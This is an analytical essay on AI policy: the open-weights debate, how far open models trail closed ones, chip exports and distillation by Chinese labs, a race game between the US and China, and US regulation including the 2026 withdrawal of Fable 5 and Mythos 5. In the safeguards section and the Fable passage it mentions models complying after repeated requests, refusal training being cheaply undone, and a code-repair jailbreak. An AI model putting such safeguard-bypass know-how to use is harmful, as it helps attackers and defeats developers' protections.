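Howard argues that most people are good and would use powerful AI to protect one another. This works against fraud, for example, because banks and their customers can learn from each attempt. It works badly against an attack that needs to succeed only once. Suppose 10 million people use an open model and one in five million of them is able and willing to use it for a catastrophic attack. The chance that there is at least one such person is

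1 − (1 − 1/5,000,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

Everyone else's good intentions do not change this figure, and they help only if defenders can stop the attack or limit the damage.

Amodei presses this point in his reply to the letter on Anthropic's website. He worries that capable models could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while vaccinating a population takes years even when governments hurry. Howard would answer that the attacker still needs equipment and materials, which governments can guard. But governments would have to guard them before the model comes out, and Amodei fears that the materials are too common to guard.

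Amodei does not support a ban on releasing model weights, because he thinks criminals would ignore it, and he calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wants compulsory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Companies that signed the letter prefer protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is sensible for a product the maker can recall, but open weights cannot be withdrawn after release, so waiting for demonstrated harm may mean acting too late.

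The letter's signatories argue that computer security defenders need models as good as the attackers'. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. OpenAI keeps its best models closed, so the episode also supports the signatories' claim that closed models are not safe by default. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot. Developers can also give defenders access to a model without releasing it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic lets vetted organisations use its hacking models to find and fix flaws without receiving the weights, according to The Next Web. But Anthropic chooses who takes part, and a small hospital may have trouble getting in.

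### How far open models trail closed ones

The delay before an open model matches the best closed one gives defenders time to prepare. Estimates of the delay range from about three to ten months, depending on the test. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI put the average for that year at four months on an index that combines many benchmarks. Mozilla found a 4.4-month lag in the length of tasks that models can complete. At the rate closed models were improving, that lag meant an open model could handle a task of about 5 hours 45 minutes when the best closed one could handle a ten-hour task.

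Developers may do better on public benchmarks because they can practise on the questions. *How far behind are open models?* finds that, across 17 benchmarks, open models trail closed ones by 4–6 months on the public benchmarks and 8–10 months on those with private questions. The gap also varies between open models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated on 3 December 2026 that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

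AISI tested models' hacking ability on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. The main network test was a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. It kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. The networks had no active defenders, so a real attack would be harder. In 2025 AISI had measured a lag of 6–10 months, which suggests that the gap was closing. However, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of 6–7 months for GLM-5.3, the next version.

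A short lag strengthens the case for open models as competitors and weakens the case that society has time to adapt. It also affects how much harm a single release can do. If people can already download a model that writes good attack software, releasing another of the same quality adds little danger. The first release to make a new dangerous ability public matters most, so a rule could apply only to that release.

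### Safeguards and misuse

Safeguards did little to slow AISI's testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but usually complied after a few more requests. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2 would help write software that exploits security flaws, and that it blocked fewer sensitive questions about biology than American models did. Its developer could have trained it to refuse more often, but people who have the weights can often undo that training cheaply. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data may be harder to undo, because a user would have to teach the model the missing knowledge.

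In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Mozilla publishes the code for a fix before users receive the update, so anyone who can read the code can briefly work out which flaw it repairs while users are still unprotected. Finding and exploiting such flaws used to take scarce expertise. Software makers can send updates out faster, but not every organisation installs them immediately.

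These measurements show what open models can do, but there is much less evidence about what criminals have done with them. The best-documented misuse involves closed models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic noticed because the hackers were using its service, and it closed their accounts. If they had run an open model on their own machines, no developer would have seen anything. The lack of similar reports about open models is therefore only weak evidence that people seldom misuse them.

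### Weights without computing power

Verdon and Howard want to spread power, but the power a model gives someone depends on how many copies they can run as well as on having the weights. If one server can run 100 copies of a model, someone with a single server has 100 assistants, while a company with 10,000 servers has a million. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) contrasts the computers of the 1970s, which became smaller and spread into homes, with AI systems, which have been getting bigger and moving into larger data centres.

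When Meta released the Llama 4 models in 2025, Howard pointed out that they were too large for consumer graphics cards even when compressed (quoted in Willison, *Initial impressions of Llama 4*). Epoch AI found that year that models small enough for such cards match a frontier model's performance within about a year, so individuals can own good models but not the best ones.

In his 2023 essay, he also assumed that a company shut out of the best models could train its own for about $100 million. He gave annual sales of $7 billion for the smallest firm on a list of the world's 2,000 largest, so training a model would take 1.4% of that firm's revenue. If training costs $2 billion, it would take 29%. The higher cost makes his fear of concentration more convincing, but it also makes the public more dependent on the few organisations that can afford to train a model and are willing to publish it.

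In a June 2026 thread that Willison quotes, Howard wrote that he did not want to slow the use of AI to improve AI, but to "open it up and democratize it". Publishing weights would let more researchers take part, but those with the most chips could still run the most experiments and might pull further ahead.

Releasing model weights spreads the ability to do damage more evenly than it spreads power, because a $1,000 attack on a web browser needs very little computing, while standing up to a company with a million AI workers needs a great deal. The argument for release is stronger for governments and large institutions, which can run open models in their own data centres, and for businesses that can choose among many hosting companies. They would no longer depend on OpenAI or Anthropic, though most would still depend on Nvidia's chips.

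### Meta's change of course

For years Meta was the largest American company to publish the weights of its leading models. When it released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote an open letter comparing open models to Linux, the free operating system that displaced costly closed ones. He said Meta did not want to depend on a competitor's platform the way it depended on Apple's phones. He added that Meta lost little by giving its models away because it did not sell access to them. He also thought open models would be safer, since more people could inspect them.

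Zuckerberg thought open weights would be safe despite malicious users, because governments and large institutions would have the same models and could use their far greater computing power to keep small groups of criminals in check. Verdon, by contrast, wants open weights to limit the power of large institutions. Zuckerberg's argument is weaker for biological weapons, because a government's extra computing power might not help it vaccinate people in time.

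In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, which Epoch AI lists as available only through Meta's own service. Muse Spark scored 155.1 on Epoch's index, against 151.6 for Kimi K2.6, an open model that Moonshot released twelve days later. Meta nonetheless signed the letter defending open weights in July 2026.

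Zuckerberg did not promise to publish every model forever, and signing a letter against a ban is consistent with keeping some models closed. Meta could also argue that releasing Muse Spark's weights would have given the public abilities it did not yet have. But commercial reasons explain the decision at least as well. A company that is behind can use free models to attract developers and undercut the leaders. Once it has a model it can sell, it has more to lose by giving its models away. OpenAI made a similar choice in August 2025. It published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and, two days later, released the closed GPT-5, which scored about nine points higher on the same index.

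Companies that stop releasing weights can also start again. Mozilla reported in September 2026 that a major American laboratory had returned to open weights. People who want AI to stay widely available cannot rely on companies whose reasons for publishing change with their position in the market. Publicly funded models would be more dependable, and Mozilla describes one that a Swiss consortium trained on public supercomputers and released with its data and code. But a government that paid for a frontier model would also gain some control over it, which Verdon would be unlikely to welcome.

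### No limit, a capability limit or closed champions

Andreessen and Verdon want no legal limit on open models, and Howard wants to regulate how people use them. Zuckerberg's later position implies a limit on how capable an open model can be, at least for his own company, and Buterin's ideas require such a limit at some point. The limit could depend on whether a new model would enable attacks that existing open models do not, and whether defenders were ready for them. Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, reject the choice between powerful laboratories and uncontrolled spread, and want research on how to combine safety with decentralised innovation.

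A capability limit raises the problem of who would set it. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) accuses Anthropic of opposing a ban in name while wanting to outlaw whatever makes open models good. A test that only a model with company monitoring could pass would amount to a ban on the most capable open models. That might be justified for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, but large laboratories would have a motive to extend the ban to models that only threatened their business. Amodei says that less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, should be exempt. This would protect most small developers, but not a newcomer whose models became as capable as those of the large laboratories.

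Some people who want to build superintelligence quickly would not publish leading models. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who has criticised e/acc, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that American laboratories should guard their weights and methods like military secrets. He expected the government to take charge of the work eventually, and he thinks this is the safest way to reach superintelligence. Verdon sees danger in a government controlling the strongest AI while everyone else goes without, and thinks open weights should prevent it.

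## The dispute over China

Many accelerationists say the United States must not slow down, because China would then take the lead in AI and decide how the rest of the world uses it. Andreessen made this argument in 2023 and Aschenbrenner in 2024, but Andreessen wants private companies to win the race, while Aschenbrenner expects the government to take over. People who accept the argument also disagree about whether to sell China advanced chips and what to do when Chinese companies learn from American models.

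### The race argument

Andreessen ends his 2023 essay by arguing that "the single greatest risk of AI", ahead of rogue machines or unemployment, is that China achieves global dominance rather than the West. He expects the Chinese Communist Party to spread its AI wherever it powers 5G networks, lends money under its Belt and Road programme or offers popular apps such as TikTok. He sums up his strategy as "We win, they lose" (quoted in Guzman 2023), and wants companies, scientists and governments to drive Western AI to "absolute global dominance".

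The following month he said that talk of AI policy in Washington becomes "a completely different conversation" once someone brings up China, according to Fortune (2023). The argument is therefore useful to opponents of regulation, whether or not it is sound.

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the chapter on China in his essay *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner explains why the lead would matter. He imagines billions of automated scientists squeezing a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that speed, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 or 30 years of ordinary progress. He compares this to the advantage American-led forces had over Iraq in 1991. The two armies were about the same size, but the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. He thinks the leading country could even find and destroy a rival's nuclear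 submarines, so the country that fell behind could not rely on deterrence.

All of this depends on how much AI speeds up military research. If it doubled the pace instead of multiplying it by ten, a two-year lead would be worth four years, and an army with equipment four years out of date is far from helpless. China, unlike Iraq, also has nuclear weapons. If its leaders believed America could soon disarm them, they would have a reason to attack or sabotage American data centres first. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react to such an overwhelming advantage, and complains that people who talk of leading in AI seldom say in which abilities, by how much or for how long. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that winner-takes-all thinking makes a conflict more likely, possibly over Taiwan.

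### Free markets or a government project

According to The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, Andreessen wants American companies to build AI as fast as they can, with no barriers to open-source models and no government-protected cartel. Anjney Midha, then a partner at Andreessen's firm, told a Semafor conference that people all over the world will choose American AI as long as it is the best (Semafor, 2025). He gave the example of WhatsApp, which a billion people in India use.

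Aschenbrenner (2024) draws nearly the opposite conclusion, complaining that the leading laboratories were handing their secrets to the Chinese Communist Party "on a silver platter". He expects the government to set up its own project by 2027 or 2028, because he thinks no start-up can handle superintelligence. Andreessen's firm, a16z, has attacked this kind of plan. In *Ben Horowitz* (2026), a post on its website, the firm accuses the Biden administration of playing "Manhattan Project with closed models" while Chinese developers took over open-source AI. It adds that secrecy was always a delusion because Google and OpenAI employ so many Chinese nationals, an argument that treats nationality as evidence of disloyalty.

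Andreessen and Aschenbrenner disagree partly because they mean different things by winning. Andreessen and his partners usually mean market share, with the world's phones, offices and laboratories running on American AI. Aschenbrenner means a gap in capability large enough to decide a war. Publishing a model's weights helps with market share but also gives China a copy, so protecting the gap requires keeping the model secret and giving up the customers it could have won. Even someone convinced that America must win has to choose between these goals before choosing a policy.

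Aschenbrenner also wants the lead for the sake of safety. He takes the danger of losing control of AI seriously, and expects that developers may have to pause for about six months during an intelligence explosion. A country that is 24 months ahead could do this and still lead by 18 months, but one that is two months ahead would fall four months behind. He concludes that with a two-month lead the United States would "almost certainly race, no holds barred". By this standard the United States was in a weak position in 2026, since the best Chinese open-weight models were only about three to ten months behind. The leading laboratories have stronger unreleased models, so the true gap may be larger. If it isn't, Aschenbrenner's reasoning implies that the United States would enter the reckless race he wants to avoid.

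Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes Aschenbrenner's prediction that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. Chinese companies did learn a great deal from American laboratories in that time, but much of it came from putting questions to the laboratories' publicly available models, which better locks and stricter vetting would not have prevented.

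### Selling chips to China

The United States has never settled how many advanced chips China may buy. In 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences for the most powerful ones. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China and would pay the United States 25% of the proceeds. The H200 is less powerful than Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering applications for such chips case by case.

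Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, want other countries to depend on American chips. Sacks has argued that customers who cannot buy from Nvidia will turn to its Chinese rival Huawei, which would give Huawei the money to catch up. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee in his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that America is best served when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology. He added that America should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. A company that sells to whoever pays most cannot promise this, so a government would have to enforce Huang's principle.

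Amodei has taken the other side this year. In January 2026 he called the plan to sell H200s to China "crazy" and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Testifying for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) told senators that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic has since called the export controls "incredibly successful" and attributes China's progress to talented researchers, loopholes and copying from American models.

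Aschenbrenner, though he wants to keep China behind, was much less sure that chip controls would do so. In 2024 he estimated that Huawei's chips were only two to three times worse than Nvidia's for the same money, so a $100 billion American cluster would cost China $200–300 billion. He thought electricity would matter more, and noted that in a decade China had built about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. Yet people smuggle American chips into China, which suggests that Chinese chips are too weak or too scarce and that the controls have limited China.

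Whether chip sales help or harm America depends a good deal on how soon powerful AI arrives. Suppose Chinese factories make 100 units of computing power this year. If America bans chip sales to China, their output grows by 50% a year. If America allows sales, competition slows that growth to 25%, but China can also import 100 units a year. In the first year China gets 200 units with sales and 100 under the ban. By the fourth year it gets more under the ban, about 338 units against 295. Its total supply over the first five years is almost the same either way, and after that the total is higher under the ban.

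Amodei expects AI to become far more dangerous within a year or so, so he has good reason to care about the early years. Someone who expects slow progress over decades has more reason to sell. The example assumes, in Sacks and Huang's favor, that imports would slow Chinese chipmakers, but China's government may support those companies just as strongly whatever America sells.

On 3 December 2026 Huang defended Nvidia before the Senate Banking Committee. Tim Scott, its Republican chairman, said the door had to be "slammed shut" if advanced chips were going to China. Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, accused Huang of lying to justify his sales and said he had put national security at risk for profit, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). The senators asked about smuggling, Nvidia's sales to a Singapore company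 called Megaspeed, and Huang's undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive.

*Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang admitted people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls. In his written statement, he said he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and had never given the executive confidential information. He also said no company could stop smuggling alone. Several senators wanted to subpoena Nvidia's directors, so the investigation is likely to continue.

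Even if no American chips entered China, Chinese developers could still rent them in other countries over the internet. Scott mentioned reports of this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Stan (2026) writes in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei had asked Washington in September to stop such remote access as well as chip sales and smuggling.

### The advisory on distillation

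A company can also catch up by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer sends the stronger model a huge number of questions, records the answers and trains its own model to answer similarly. Its model picks up many of the same skills without the developer having to pay for the research behind them. Companies often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

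In April 2026 the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns of this kind, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported. In September three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly got around regional restrictions through resellers known as transfer stations. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but they regard it as the "critical core" of these companies' development rather than a supplement.

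Some details of the advisory don't fit that conclusion well. The agencies say DeepSeek trained its R1 and V3 models on data it gathered between late 2024 and mid-2025. But one of the models they list, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out only in September 2025, so either the dates or the list must be wrong. They also say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and K3 came out in July, so Fable 5's answers could have influenced only the last stages of K3's training. The Moonshot list also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use.

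The Chinese companies are not necessarily innocent, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all reported attempts to distil their models. But it is unclear how much of China's progress came from distillation, because even Anthropic also credits talent and loopholes in the chip controls.

The accusation is awkward for supporters of open models, because many of the best ones are Chinese. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) wants the government to act. Tan, the president of Y Combinator, said after the advisory, "I would do nothing", and suggested that American developers of open models should be able to distil too, according to Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026). Allowing this would help American open models catch up, but make it harder for any laboratory to earn back the cost of a new discovery.

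In 2025 Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Just Security. By July 2026 he was arguing that treating Chinese open models as tainted by theft would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open source, according to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). He pointed out that two American companies, Cursor and Thinking Machines, had built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Sacks can believe that DeepSeek broke the rules and still oppose punishing Americans who use the results. But he now calls the allegations unproven, which is harder to reconcile with his 2025 statement.

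If the agencies are right that distillation is the core of China's strategy, the race argument is weaker. An American laboratory that doubled its pace would also give its imitators better answers to copy. If the laboratory stopped for a year, a Chinese company six months behind would catch up halfway through and then have to make its own discoveries. America would lose its lead for a while, but China might not get far ahead, so there is less reason to fear a pause than if China mostly innovated.

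### A two-player game

The race argument depends heavily on the risk of catastrophe, as shown by a simple game in which the United States and China each choose whether to race or hold back. The table gives one side's payoffs, and the other side's are the same with the roles reversed.

| Outcome for one side | If racing is safe | If racing is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 2 |
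| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It holds while the other races | 1 | 0 |

If racing is safe, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. A side that races gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds, and 2 instead of 1 if the other races. So both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold does not help, because each side would gain by breaking it.

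If AI is dangerous, a country that races alone gets only 2, because it may lose control of its own AI. A country that holds alone gets 0, because a catastrophe in the other country would harm it too. Each side still prefers to race if it expects the other to race, but it now prefers to hold if it expects the other to hold. If *p* is the probability that the other side holds, holding is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 1 + *p*, so holding is better when *p* is more than one half.

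It is possible to work out how much risk it takes to get from one game to the other. Start with the safe payoffs, and suppose that each country that races has a chance *x* of causing a catastrophe that reduces both sides' payoffs to 0. When the other side holds, holding is better if

3 > 4(1 − *x*)

which is true when the risk is above 25%. When the other side races, holding is better if

1 − *x* > 2(1 − *x*)²

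which is true when the risk is above 50%. Below 25%, a country should race whatever its rival does. Between 25% and 50%, it should hold if it trusts its rival to hold too. Above 50%, it should hold even if it has to do so alone.

These limits treat extinction as only slightly worse than losing to China, with a payoff of 0 instead of 1. If the payoff for a catastrophe is −10, the limits fall to about 7% and 8%. Andreessen thinks the risk is practically zero, so he can consistently recommend racing. Barnett's 4% is below the limits in both versions. Someone who wants the United States to hold even if China keeps racing must either estimate the risk as high or assign extinction a very low payoff.

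Aschenbrenner takes the danger of AI seriously but does not trust China. He calls a safety treaty "fanciful" because, he argues, a government that understood the risks would also understand the advantage of developing the technology first, and could easily break out of the agreement. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles by treaty and checked each other's by satellite. AI is harder to inspect because satellite images can show a large data centre but not what its computers are doing.

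Amodei (2026) suggests a partial answer in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with nearly the same access as employees, and compares them to the officials regulators station in banks. He would start with the democracies and then try to reach an agreement with China, if each side can check what the other does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he welcomes an American decision to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, though it cannot verify a slowdown.

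Amodei combines this offer with strict export controls, and told ChinaTalk that fearing a race and supporting the controls "aren't really opposed". The game partly supports his view. Suppose racing is safe and a shortage of chips cuts China's payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2.5. China would then prefer to hold as long as America did. But America would still gain by racing alone, so China would have little reason to trust it. Controls help bring about an agreement only if America also accepts limits that China can check.

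Chinese commentators have focused on this weakness. Stan reported that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof" that America was pursuing technological hegemony. The technology analyst Xiang Ligang objected that Amodei wants both to cooperate with China and to slow it down. The two aims can coexist, as they did when Western countries signed arms treaties with the Soviet Union while restricting the technology they sold it. But Anthropic also competes with Chinese models, as the researcher Xiao Qian pointed out, so Chinese officials have an obvious reason to doubt Amodei's motives.

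### Buterin's objection to rivalry between nations

Buterin rejects the assumption that one country can be trusted to win on everyone's behalf. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, he notes that people outside Europe learned in the nineteenth century what it meant to face industrialised opponents without industry of their own. With AI, he sees the danger that a small group in one country would decide who becomes a first-class citizen and who a second-class one. He finds it hard to take seriously the label "distillation attackers" for Chinese developers of open models.

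He also quotes a Chinese podcast about a feud among Bitcoin users, whose host describes tragedy as two right things colliding until one has to die. Rivalry between nations can be tragic in the same way. An American who wants to get there first because he thinks America is the better country is following a rule that a patriotic Chinese engineer can follow just as sincerely. If both follow it, they end up in a race that both would rather avoid.

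Aschenbrenner would reply that the two governments are not alike. He points to China's detention of about a million Uyghurs, its censorship and its mass surveillance, and he fears that a dictator with an army of obedient robots could never be overthrown. These are good reasons not to want the Chinese Communist Party to control a superintelligence. But Buterin's objection holds even if one government is much worse, since its leaders will not give up just because their opponents call themselves the good guys. His objection is less useful for deciding what America should do if China refuses every offer. Western companies that publish their models might then help a government that shares little in return.

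### Opposing state power at home and demanding it abroad

It is consistent to want the government to leave businesses alone at home and to act forcefully against foreign threats. Many classical liberals have counted defence among the few proper jobs of a state. Andreessen could take this position, but his argument about regulatory capture makes it harder to defend. If big companies can bend safety rules in their favour, a company such as Nvidia can do the same with export licences. The government also takes a quarter of the proceeds under the H200 deal, which gives it a financial reason to approve sales.

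Export controls also restrict Americans before they restrict anyone in China. Chipmakers have to investigate their customers, and cloud companies would have to find out who was renting their machines. At the hearing, Scott asked whether American companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". The security agencies want AI companies to fight distillation by watching for suspicious accounts, sharing what they find and subtly altering their answers to suspected offenders. A government can also use the same powers against its own companies. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

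Andreessen Horowitz's *American Dynamism* argues that tariffs and export controls are not enough, and calls for "massive, coordinated reinvestment in American capacity". The firm may mean that investors should do this themselves. But if the government has to coordinate it, officials would choose which industries to build up, and accelerationists who distrust officials with AI would have to explain why they trust them with shipyards and rare earths.

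Aschenbrenner avoids this inconsistency because he accepts a powerful state both at home and abroad. But he values democracy because it can correct mistakes through experiment and competition, and a secret government project would have no competitors at home and few outsiders who knew enough to notice its mistakes. He also admits that anyone who controlled a superintelligence would find it hard to resist the "terrible temptation" to crush opposition. He trusts the American constitution to restrain the people in charge, but courts, legislators and voters could not restrain actions that were kept secret from them.

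## Accelerationists and US regulation in 2025 and 2026

American opponents of AI regulation had a president on their side from January 2025. In June 2026, his administration forced a company to withdraw two of the world's most capable AI models, without a published rule or a hearing. People who had agreed for years about which laws to oppose then had to say what they wanted instead.

### Four positions on AI law

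Some accelerationists want no rules written specifically for AI. Verdon thinks having none is best for now. David Sacks, who was Trump's AI czar until the first half of 2026, rejects any agency dedicated to regulating AI. Fortune (2026) reports that he called the idea "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences.

Andreessen would deal with misuse by enforcing existing laws. This approach punishes people after they do something wrong and barely addresses a model that nobody has misused yet.

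Andreessen's firm has also come to favour a single light federal law that would override, or preempt, state laws on the same subject. Leading the Future, a political network he helps fund, campaigns for this. Preemption determines only which government sets the rules. A federal law could replace state rules with stricter ones, weaker ones or none at all.

Buterin proposes relying partly on liability for harm, which would require new legislation. Some opponents of regulation also talk about liability, but they mean that existing liability law is enough.

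### SB 1047 and the attempt to override state laws

Opponents of regulation organised on a large scale against SB 1047, a bill that California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut the models down and take reasonable care to prevent disasters, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that didn't comply, so the bill combined liability with rules that applied before any harm occurred.

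Andreessen Horowitz and Howard opposed SB 1047, and OpenAI argued that Congress should regulate instead. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out large, expensive models although smaller ones could be just as dangerous in risky settings. Critics also complained that the bill would crush start-ups. This was a weak objection to the bill's direct duties, since very few start-ups could spend $100 million on one model. It was stronger for start-ups that built on Meta's open models, because Meta might have stopped publishing them.

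A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. By then the industry had turned to Congress. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by a single vote, a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The bill included no federal safety rules to replace them. Many Republicans disliked the provision too, because it threatened state laws that protect children and artists, and on 1 July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. An attempt to override state AI laws through the annual defence bill also failed.

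Trump then acted alone, ordering the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws his officials considered too burdensome. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so both measures put pressure on states instead. The White House published a National Policy Framework for AI in March 2026. By July there was also a discussion draft of a federal bill with transparency rules and security tests for leading models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

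The industry's main argument for preemption is that a company cannot follow fifty sets of rules. This argument is stronger the more the rules differ. Suppose that complying with the first state's law costs a developer $1 million, and that each of the other 49 states passes a near copy that adds $50,000. The total is $3.45 million. If every state wrote a completely different law that cost $1 million to comply with, the total would be $50 million. New York's law of December 2025 follows California's closely, so the burden for the largest developers was closer to the lower figure. Laws on other uses of AI, such as hiring, vary more.

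### The June order and the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Trump administration had planned to do more about dangerous models than its reputation suggested. According to The Next Web, officials scrapped a draft order in May that would have required 90 days of testing, and argued for weeks about its replacement. Trump signed a shorter version on 2 June 2026 without the usual ceremony.

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a "voluntary framework". The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, and would help choose those partners. The order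 states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". To address misuse, it tells the attorney general to enforce existing laws on identity fraud, hacking and wire fraud, much as Andreessen had proposed.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department notified Anthropic by letter that it was using its export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Kahn, 2026). The ban came three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, and it covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the only way to be sure of complying was to switch both models off for everyone.

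Sacks, who had recently left his position, made the government's case in a post that *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (2026) reproduces among other reactions. According to him, Fable was Mythos with safeguards added, so anyone who bypassed the safeguards had a powerful hacking tool. He said a trusted partner had found a jailbreak that did this, and the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. "Dario refused," Sacks wrote. The partner was apparently Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, whose chief executive had talked to officials including the Treasury secretary.

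Anthropic replied that the government had described the jailbreak only verbally, and that the jailbreak involved asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. It said the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other companies' models could find them too. Anthropic added that no developer could stop every jailbreak, so the same standard "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

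A model that can repair software can also help attackers, because someone who asks it to fix a program can compare the old code with the new and see where the weakness was. The more reliably the model fixes flaws, the more an attacker can learn from it. Developers can make it refuse more often, but that makes it less useful to people defending the software. Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security, read a report on the jailbreak at Anthropic's request and thought the government had overreacted.

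The government lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic give Mythos to more than 100 named agencies and companies, including their foreign employees. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the letter. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote on X that his department had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026). DW reports that Anthropic had to agree to look for and deal with security problems. The company also trained a better filter against the reported technique. Requests that the filter blocks go to an older model, Opus 4.8, so the settlement left users with somewhat worse help on ordinary code.

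The Trump administration treated OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, similarly but more gently. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that Altman discussed it with Lutnick and told his staff that a restricted launch was "not our preferred long term model". On 26 June OpenAI opened the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company described its own case as voluntary, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the general public on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

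### How opponents of regulation reacted

Some people who had wanted less regulation were appalled. In the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), Adam Thierer, a libertarian who has long opposed AI regulation, said the administration's priority now seemed to be "taking down Anthropic". His objection was consistent with his opposition to regulation, even though Anthropic wants more regulation than he does.

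In *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, Constantin (2026) reports that executives at leading AI companies told Politico these improvised controls did more damage than anything the Biden administration had proposed. Many in the industry had given money to Trump because they feared Biden's safety policies. The executives did not give their names. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) helps explain why, reporting that companies feared they might be targeted next if they pressed the White House for answers. The same article quotes Saif Khan, a former Biden technology adviser, who called the new system "almost vibes-based". Khan had a reason to make Biden's approach look better, but the executives did not.

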